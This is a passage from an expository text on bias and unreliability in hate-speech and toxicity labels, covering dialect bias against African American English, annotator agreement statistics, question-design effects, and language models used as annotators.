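Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test on five corpora, including the one Davidson helped to build. They trained a simple classifier on each corpus and applied it to tweets by users who, according to the same Blodgett model, wrote mostly in "black-aligned" or mostly "white-aligned" language.

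| Training corpus | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (2016) | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and others (2017) | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson and others (2017) | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and others (2018) | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
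| Founta and others (2018) | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus labelled 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones as "racism", the only label with a clear difference in that direction. Feminist and anti-racism activists coded the Waseem (2016) corpus, but they didn't necessarily know African American English, and the classifier trained on their labels still flagged black-aligned tweets for sexism almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

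Sampling probably contributed to these gaps. Davidson's corpus came from a search for Hatebase terms, some of which are common in African American English, so the search returned many tweets in the dialect. A classifier can then learn the dialect as a shortcut, as one trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus learned the word "commentator". *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found topics in Founta's corpus that were both strongly associated with the dialect and disproportionately labelled abusive.

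None of these comparisons proves that the coders were wrong, because the tweets in African American English in the corpora may really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

### Telling coders about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether the coders' ignorance of the dialect mattered by showing three separate groups of crowd workers the same tweets with different information about them. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two corpora, balanced by dialect and label. A control group of 110 saw only the text. A second group of 143 also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the text and the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged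 each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English. The mean counts "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| Question | What coders saw | Yes | Maybe | No | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | text only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
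| Offensive to anyone? | likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone? | likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | text only | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you? | likely dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% | 0.30 |
| Offensive to you? | likely race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 0.25 |

All the differences from the control group are statistically significant except the dialect group's difference on "offensive to you". The tweets were the same in every group, so their content can't explain the differences. Some of the "offensive" labels in the control group depended on what the coders didn't know.

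The experiment does not show how much of the change came from knowing the dialect or race. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words, including the ending "-ass", are considered harmless in African American English or when Black people use them, and workers may just have applied that rule. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, so their own attitudes to race may have affected their responses.

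The experiment also does not establish which labels were correct. But a tweet's intended readers would usually have the added information. If validity means matching what a text means to the people who write and read it, there is a stronger case for the labels made with that information.

### How shared errors raise agreement

Coders who don't know African American English are likely to misread the same tweets, because they all rely on what the words mean in their own English. These shared errors count as agreement, so they raise Krippendorff's alpha.

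Suppose three coders label tweets, half of which are truly offensive. Each coder labels 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Any two coders agree on 82% of the tweets, which gives an alpha of about 0.64. The majority label is right on 97%, because two coders seldom mislabel the same tweet. Now suppose a second team's only mistake is to mark every tweet with a swear word as offensive, and 15% of all tweets contain a swear word but are harmless. These coders always agree, so their labels are more reliable than the first team's, with an alpha of 1, but less valid, because the majority label is right on only 85% of the tweets.

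The same thing happens when a team scores a classifier against the coders' labels. With two categories, the classifier and the reference label agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of cases and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100% of cases.

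| Classifier is truly right on | Errors compared with the coders' | Both right | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | independent | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 90% | identical | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 95% | independent | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 100% | none | 90% | 0% | 90% |

These coders are right on 90% of cases, so a perfect classifier scores 90% against their labels. A classifier that is right on 95% of cases scores only 86% if its errors are unrelated to theirs, while a worse one that has learned all their mistakes scores 100%. A developer who picks the model with the highest score would pick the one that copies the coders. In practice the errors will overlap only in part, but training on the coders' labels increases the overlap.

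For the same reason, the figure of 46.3% may understate how often the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African American English. Suppose the coders mislabel 40 of 100 harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, and the classifier flags all 40. Those flags are counted as correct in the evaluation. If the classifier also flags 28 of the other 60 tweets, the measured rate of wrongly flagged tweets is 47% (28 of 60), but the true rate is 68% (68 of 100).

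### Random and systematic disagreement

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated how different kinds of coder error affect a classifier. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels in five categories and a single feature related to the label, sometimes weakly and sometimes strongly. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, producing 200 versions that ranged from no agreement beyond chance to perfect agreement. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

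When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. Random errors contain no pattern, so the network did not learn them, and the test against the corrupted labels counted some of its correct answers as wrong. Data with low agreement could still train a good classifier.

The result reversed when coders overused one category. The network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. Reidsma and Carletta measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to alpha. No single kappa threshold guarantees that a good score is accurate, because the level at which scores became misleading depended on how strongly the feature was related to the label. When the relationship was very strong, scores became misleading below a kappa of about 0.55. When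 it was strong or moderate, this happened at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and when it was weak, it could happen above 0.8.

The simulated coders made the same number of mistakes but not necessarily on the same items, which is why overusing a category lowered kappa. If coders all misread "I saw his ass yesterday" in the same way, their labels still agree, so kappa would not fall.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are related. If the labels are related, the disagreement contains a pattern that a classifier could learn. The test works only with three or more categories, because with two, one coder's label determines the other's whenever they disagree. It also can't reveal mistakes that all the coders share. To find those, a team has to bring in coders who differ in the relevant way, such as speakers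 of African American English, or change what the coders know, as Sap and colleagues did.

Researchers also use human labels to check programs that were not trained on them. In *In Validations We Trust*, Song, Tolochko and colleagues (2020) used large-scale simulations to compare an automated method's performance against human coding with its performance against a true standard. Researchers were substantially more likely to draw the wrong conclusion about the method when the quality of the human coding was not ensured. Song and colleagues therefore call for high-quality validation data in political communication research, where they say this "gold standard" often goes unchecked. *Whose truth is it anyway* objects to assumptions in this line of work, including that each text has a single correct interpretation and that consensus among coders guarantees a valid one. The experiment by Sap and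 colleagues supports the objection about consensus.

### Inferred dialect and swear words

Sap and colleagues inferred dialect with a model that relies on word frequencies, as did Davidson and colleagues in their 2019 study. If the model counts certain swear words as signs of African American English, and coders count the same words as signs of offence, the inferred dialect will correlate with the offence labels even if coders handle everything else in the dialect correctly. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility.

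Tweets by users who reported their own race partly answer the objection. A gap on "offensive" remained, but it was smaller, at about 1.5 to 1 compared with about 2 to 1 for inferred dialect. A smaller gap is to be expected, because many African Americans tweet in other kinds of English.

Sap and colleagues also recalculated the correlations in the two corpora many times, each time leaving out tweets that contained a particular word. Nearly all the correlations remained, except that the one for the label "hateful" in Founta's corpus fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use without hostility.

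In Davidson and colleagues' data, this word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Founta's corpus classified over 90% of the tweets containing it as hateful in both groups, which accounts for about 1.9 of the 5 percentage points between the groups' rates for "hateful". Among tweets containing "bitch", the same classifier classified 7.4% of the black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful, so something other than "bitch" was raising the rate for black-aligned tweets.

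Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tested the effect of swearing by replacing the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass". A classifier trained on Davidson's corpus labelled 96% of the original tweets offensive, but only 64% of the edited versions. With a classifier trained on Founta's corpus, the share labelled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51% and the share labelled "hateful" from 28% to 5%. Tweets with any of four grammatical features typical of the dialect, such as "he be working", got about the same labels as tweets without them.

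Swear words therefore explain a good part of the flagging, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap between dialects they explain, because it included no white-aligned tweets for comparison. The editing was also imperfect. In a check of 50 edited tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word test in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice* and broadly confirmed the result, though the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

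Whether swearing justifies the labels depends on the construct they are meant to measure. If a forum bans swearing, a coder who marks "his ass" as a violation is right, whatever the dialect. But the coders of Davidson's corpus had instructions to judge the whole tweet in context rather than by particular words, however offensive, so labelling a friendly tweet offensive because of one word is a mistake.

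### Correcting the labels or the model

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of remedy on Founta's corpus, with "abusive" and "hateful" merged into "toxic". The first kept the labels and changed the training, either by discouraging the model from relying on dialect or by dropping examples that were suspiciously easy to predict. The second corrected the labels. The researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

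| Training | Harmless tweets in the dialect wrongly flagged | F1 on the original test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 0.923 |
| Best method without relabelling | 13.7% | 0.926 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 0.916 |

Correcting the labels reduced false alarms the most but gave the lowest F1 of the three. Zhou and colleagues warn that this F1 is not fully reliable, because the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels and a model can score better by exploiting it. Some of the drop in F1 may come from tweets that the model trained on corrected labels got right and the coders got wrong.

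The improvement may not be due to dialect alone. GPT-3 often removed swear words when it rewrote tweets, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", so the method also corrected labels that coders had based on swearing. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, warn against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting coders who speak the dialect.

### Language models as coders

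Researchers now often use language models instead of people to label texts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations on pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. He wrote the dialect into the texts, so no model had to infer it. The changes were mostly grammatical, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't".

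Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the dialect versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, with an average gap of 15.3 points. Both results come from only 20 pairs of short messages, and newer models may behave differently from those tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results also suggest that grammar can matter. Harris and colleagues found that it had little effect, perhaps because comparing different tweets is a less sensitive test than comparing matched pairs.

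Having several models vote is unlikely to remove a bias that nearly all of them share. Törnberg also argues that the usual safeguard, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels, is unlikely to reveal the bias. If 20 of the 200 posts in a check are in African American English, a gap of 9 percentage points means about two extra flags, which a researcher would easily attribute to chance. If the human coders misread the same two posts, the check would count those labels as agreement.

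The bias can also affect chatbot training. Many developers use reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English, and often scored these texts below their mainstream equivalents.

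Telling a language model about the dialect may not help as it did with human coders. A study listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository used models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt increased the share of African American English tweets given labels such as "hate" or "offensive". The human coders in the experiment by Sap and colleagues had also read that certain words are harmless in the dialect. Naming the dialect without explaining how its speakers use those words could instead lead a model to apply stereotypes it has learned about them.

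## The same 3,000 tweets coded under different question designs

Coders' answers depend on how a question is asked as well as on what they know. Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording affect answers, such as asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Two linked experiments tested for similar effects in hate-speech coding, one with people and one with language models. Both used the same 3,000 tweets and kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed.

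### Five versions of the screen

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from Davidson's corpus, which came from a search for words reported as hate speech, and discarded the old labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, but each person was randomly assigned to one of five versions of the annotation screen. Each coder labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet was labelled by three coders in every version.

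| Version | How coders answered | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one screen per tweet: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
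| E | all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Every version used the same tweets, but coders using version D applied the hate-speech label a quarter more often than those using version A, a difference of about 600 labels in 9,000.

Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures in version A. Coders may have ticked one box and moved on when two applied, or seeing the categories side by side may have made them dwell on the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. They think version A is probably the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. In versions D and E, coders applied each category less often when it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

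Kern and colleagues compared the majority label each tweet received in each version. Across pairs of versions, Krippendorff's alpha for these labels ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. These low figures can't be attributed to the screen alone, because each version also had different coders. Two groups of three people using the same screen would also have disagreed on many tweets, but Kern and colleagues don't report how many.

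### Classifiers trained on each version

Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each version to train BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750, repeating this ten times with different random settings. They measured balanced accuracy, which for hate speech is the average of a classifier's accuracy on hateful tweets and its accuracy on the others. The hate-speech classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on the test labels from all five versions combined, and the offensive-language classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

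Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage on labels from the version they were trained on, but scores did depend on which version supplied the test labels. Hate-speech classifiers scored highest on labels from version A, while offensive-language classifiers scored below average on them. A developer could therefore get a better or worse score for the same classifier by changing the screen used to code the test set.

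The classifiers' hate-speech predictions agreed more closely than the human labels did, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84 between versions. A classifier trained on thousands of labels averages out many individual errors, so much of the disagreement between the human labels was probably noise. The area under the ROC curve for hate speech varied only from 0.79 to 0.81. On this evidence, the choice of screen matters more to a researcher who counts hateful tweets than to one who trains a classifier to rank them.

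### Seven language models and twelve designs

In 2023 Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were also vulnerable to these effects. Several of them later took part in a test, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same tweets to seven models. The researchers varied three things about the task:

- whether the prompt asked about both categories with offensive language first, about both with hate speech first, or about each in a separate prompt
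- whether it contained one tweet or six
- whether it asked for a confidence score with each label.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. All of them used the same definitions and basic instructions, which were a short text with examples rather than a platform's full policy. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output.

A researcher might choose any of these designs for ordinary reasons, such as cost. Putting six tweets in a prompt cut the cost of three runs with GPT-5.4 from $12.33 to $3.09, but it also raised the share of tweets the model labelled hateful by an average of 3.6 percentage points, or about 108 of the 3,000.

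The table shows agreement on both categories, measured by kappa. The figures for each model are means, and the last row gives medians. To compare a model's labels between designs and with people's labels, Reiter and colleagues used the label the model gave most often in its three runs.

| Model | Same design, repeated runs | Different designs | With the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
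| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| All (median) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Llama 4 had the highest agreement between runs, but four of the other six models agreed better with the human majority, so a researcher who chose a model by repeatability alone would have passed them over. One of the four, GPT-5.4, was also steadier than Llama 4 across question designs.

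The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

The models reacted differently to the same changes in question design, so no general correction is available. Compared with separate prompts, asking about both categories in one prompt, with offensive language first, raised the share of tweets that Mistral Large 3 labelled as hate speech by 11.7 percentage points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's share by 5.5. Putting six tweets in a prompt raised the hate-speech share for three models and lowered it for four.

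### Working out the design effect

A survey's margin of error normally covers only sampling variance, the variation that comes from drawing one random sample rather than another. The design effect is the total variance of an estimate divided by its sampling variance. Survey statisticians use it to compare complicated samples with simple random ones, and Reiter and colleagues use it to show how much uncertainty the choice of model and task design adds.

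On average, the models labelled about a third of the tweets hateful. For a simple random sample of 3,000 tweets, the standard deviation of that share due to sampling would be √(0.33 × 0.67 / 3,000) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points. The table adds the other sources of variation. The variances of independent sources can be added, unlike their standard deviations.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Variance | Design effect so far |
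|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.72 | 32.7 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | 48.0 | 110.6 |

The variances add up to 81.6, and dividing that by 0.74 gives about 110. The published figure of 110.6 comes from unrounded numbers. The design effect for offensive language is 76.7.

The total standard deviation for hate speech is about 9 points. A researcher who considered only sampling variation would report 33% with a 95% interval from about 31% to 35%. With every source of variation included, the interval runs from about 15% to 51%. The total variance is 110.6 times the sampling variance, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 27 tweets (3,000 / 110.6) with no variation from the model or the design.

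The design effect of 110 depends on the number of tweets coded, so researchers can't assume it holds in other studies. Coding more tweets reduces the sampling variance but not the variance from the design or the model. With 300 tweets the design effect would be about 12, and with 300,000 it would be over 10,000, although the total standard deviation would be roughly 9 points in both cases. For a researcher who has already chosen a model, the relevant design effect for 3,000 tweets is about 45, averaged over these seven models.

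The choice of tweets probably also made the shifts larger. Kern and colleagues deliberately included tweets with different levels of disagreement, and the original coders had been split on 64% of the tweets in the sample. An ordinary sample would contain fewer borderline cases, so altering the design should change fewer labels.

### The spread for people and for models

Across the five screens shown to people, the share of tweets labelled hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. None of these screens included a confidence question, so Reiter and colleagues compared them with the six model designs that also lacked one. The standard deviation across those designs was 5.1 points, 1.9 times as large. For offensive language, it was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people, a ratio of 1.4. The screens and prompts differed in other ways, so these ratios are only approximate.

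The comparison is also between a crowd and a single coder. About 180 people used each screen, and if a layout led some to label more tweets hateful and others to label fewer, those effects partly cancelled out. The figure for models includes the layout's effects on each model's labels. Adding up the average effects that Reiter and colleagues report for all seven models gives a spread of about 1.7 points for hate speech, compared with the crowd's 2.7, and about 3.5 for offensive language, compared with the crowd's 3.3. So the results don't show that a model is more sensitive to the design than an individual person is. But researchers who use one model don't get the averaging that a crowd provides.

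The paper also compares design effects of 13 to 15 for people with 76.7 and 110.6 for models. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the figures for models include variation from the choice of model.

Testing a question design on people wouldn't show how a model will respond to it. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that the models labelled offensive by 2.7 points when offensive language came first.

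### Why confidence scores are not enough

Six of the designs asked for a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Reiter and colleagues tested whether these scores could show which labels to distrust by measuring expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual agreement with human coders. If a model gives 100 labels with 90% confidence and 80 of them match a human coder's, the gap for those labels is 10 percentage points.

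For hate speech, the average gap between a model's confidence and its agreement with its own labels was 5.9 points when those labels came from another question design, and 9.6 points when they came from another run of the same design. The gap was 11.1 points for agreement with the human majority and 16.3 points for agreement with an individual coder. The model's confidence was therefore closer to its agreement with itself than with people.

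Confidence scores can have a small average gap and still fail to identify the unstable labels. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every tweet, and 90% of its labels stay the same under another design. The gap is zero, but the scores don't help identify the 10% that change.

The confidence scores were partly useful for identifying labels that changed between designs, more so than the paper's conclusions suggest. When a tweet whose hate-speech label changed was compared with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first 93% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 74% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. With most of these models, a researcher who relied on low confidence to find unstable labels would still miss many of them.

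Confidence scores also depend on the question design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so a rule that keeps only labels with confidence above 85% would keep different tweets under different designs. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points on average and lowering Llama 3.1 8B's hate-speech share by 12.3 points.

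Confidence also doesn't reveal differences between models. On average, GPT-5.4 was 94% confident in its hate-speech labels and GPT-4o-mini 86%, although GPT-4o-mini labelled more than twice as many tweets as hateful. If a researcher drops the tweets with doubtful labels, those that remain are mostly easy ones, and the share of hate among them may differ from the share in the whole sample.

### "As reliably as humans"

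Comparisons of language models with human coders often mix two kinds of agreement. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported "intercoder agreement" of 91% for ChatGPT at its default setting, 97% for ChatGPT at a less random setting, 79% for trained coders and 56% for crowd workers. The ChatGPT figures measure agreement between two runs of one model with the same prompt, while the human figures measure agreement between two people.

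The human equivalent of a repeated run is asking the same person again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 people label 96 texts for hate speech twice, at least two weeks apart. The annotators gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Half the texts were in a different language the second time, but agreement was no lower on those. The models' median of 0.91 is much higher. The texts and instructions differed between the studies, but a gap this large suggests that most of these models repeat their answers more consistently than people do.

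In Krippendorff's terms this is stability, not replicability. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the text + the coder's lasting tendencies + noise of the moment

Repeated runs differ only by random variation. If a model tends to label every insult as hate speech, it will do so in all three runs, and they will agree. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.38 points for hate speech, but that figure doesn't include variation from choices another team might well make with the same definitions, such as using a different model or putting several tweets in one prompt.

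*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a stronger case for the models by comparing their labels with those of several people. The three researchers had 13 models code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They coded every text themselves with the same codebooks, without discussing difficult cases. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided people, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. The researchers conclude that a model's disagreement with a human coder shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake.

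The tweet experiments partly support this conclusion. A kappa of 0.54 with the human majority is similar to the agreement between human majorities from different screens, which was only 0.48 to 0.60 on hate speech, though higher on offensive language. A model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other under one design and still label a very different number of tweets as hateful under another. The main comparison by Nakamura and colleagues can't rule this out because it uses one prompt format, although they tested other prompts in a separate check.

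Reiter and colleagues did not test how much the exact wording of a prompt matters, and researchers disagree about it. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, found that labels could change significantly between prompts with the same meaning, especially when the task required interpretation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 13 million labels from 18 models to study how often a researcher would draw a wrong statistical conclusion from them. Differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in that risk. But a researcher free to choose among the tested models and prompts could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

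Reiter and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a prevalence compare at least two reasonable designs on the same texts, and that studies which depend on the exact figure report the range across more designs. Comparing groups or years may be safer than reporting a single prevalence. If a design adds 5 percentage points to the hate-speech share in both 2024 and 2025, the measured change between the years is still correct. But it is distorted if the design affects the two years differently, for instance because one year had more ambiguous posts.

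None of these comparisons shows whether the labels capture hate speech as defined, and Reiter and colleagues state that their experiment does not test validity. They take the distinction from *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research that treats validity as a precondition for interpreting any measure of a model's performance.

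One example that Kern and colleagues showed their coders is a tweet asking why nobody boycotts the "racist" Redskins, an American football team whose name was a slur for Native Americans. The instructions class the tweet as offensive language but not hate speech, because its author is objecting to racism. A model that labels it hateful in every run and under all twelve designs is consistent but wrong by the definition it was given.

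Large differences between designs show that some of the labels are invalid. The same tweets can't be both 14.5% and 53.0% hateful under one definition, so at least one of those combinations of model and design must give a very inaccurate rate. To find out which, researchers would need evidence from outside the experiment, such as experts' judgments of whether each tweet meets the definition.

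## Toxicity labels on which coders disagree

Experts can check labels against a definition only if the definition determines the correct label. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity often doesn't, because it depends partly on how readers react. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

Suppose three of five coders label a comment toxic and two do not. The majority label leaves out the two who disagreed. They may have labelled it by mistake, or they may not find the comment toxic and would give it the same label again next week.

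### Separating opinions from slips

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how much of this disagreement is stable. They used 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, each rated by four to ten coders. They defined a coder's primary label as the one the coder would give most often if asked about the same comment many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Any other answer counts as a slip.

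The dataset includes about 100,000 ratings from coders who saw the same comment more than once. If a coder slips with probability p each time, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-disagreement, r, therefore gives the slip rate:

r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

People contradict themselves more often on borderline comments, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by the share of coders who had voted "toxic" and calculated r for each group. Where that share was 55% to 60%, r was 0.291, so p was about 0.18.

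The next step removes the slips from the vote:

share who hold the view = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a 3 to 2 vote, the observed share is 0.6 and the corrected share is about 0.65. Slips made the panel look a little more divided than it was, but about 35% of coders still don't consider the comment toxic. (Gordon and colleagues give 54% and 28% for a vote of 6 to 4, with the other 18% set aside as slips, which is the same ratio.)

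Finally, they draw ten new labels for each comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's single decision with all ten. A classifier that flags the 3 to 2 comment is right on six or seven of the ten. The table shows the results for a popular classifier from Jigsaw's competition and for a hypothetical ideal one that always predicts the majority label.

| Classifier | Test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
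|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | majority | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real | individual, slips removed | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Ideal | majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal | individual, slips removed | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Ideal | individual, as recorded | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |

The ideal classifier's recall of 0.494 means that just over half of all stable "toxic" judgments came from outvoted coders. No amount of training on majority labels would teach a classifier to find those judgments. The method lowers scores less on some other tasks. An ideal classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7% at deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, and 91.1% at naming the objects in photographs.

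Gordon and colleagues describe the ideal classifier's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of recall, which a classifier can raise by flagging more comments. The real classifier already has slightly higher recall than the ideal one. The ideal classifier also outputs only yes or no. A program that ranked comments by the share of coders who object would have a higher ROC AUC than the ideal classifier's 0.734, so that figure is not a strict ceiling.

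The correction for slips is also rough. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases where a coder had rated the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed about 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary labels and primary labels, and about 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. Another way of estimating slips, for datasets without repeated ratings, put the ideal classifier's recall at 0.623 instead of 0.494. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but it is large under either estimate.

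### Accuracy on a 3 to 2 vote

Suppose a test has 100 comments, each labelled by five coders. The coders are unanimous on 70 and split 3 to 2 on the other 30. Classifier A matches the majority on all 100 comments, while classifier B matches it only on the 70 unanimous ones.

| | Accuracy against the majority | Agreement with individual coders |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 440 of 500 votes (88%) |
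| Classifier B | 70% | 410 of 500 votes (82%) |

A and B differ by 30 points in accuracy but by only 6 points in agreement with the coders. Accuracy counts each divided comment as correct for A and wrong for B, although A agrees with three coders and B agrees with two.

The majority label may also change with the panel. If 60% of all potential coders find a comment toxic, a random panel of five will label it toxic by majority about 68% of the time, and two such panels will give the same label only 57% of the time. With 25 coders per panel, the majority would be "toxic" about 85% of the time. A larger panel therefore makes the label more repeatable, but 40% of potential coders would still disagree that the comment is toxic.

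### Attitudes behind the ratings

Stable disagreement between coders is harder to dismiss if it is related to their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted no group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

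For the anti-Black posts, the strongest predictor of a coder's ratings was their score on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Coders who scored higher on it gave lower racism ratings (correlation −0.57), and the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between coders. Racism ratings were higher among coders who thought hate speech harmful (0.53) and lower among those who valued the freedom to offend (−0.47). The coder's own race mattered less. Black coders rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white coders 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

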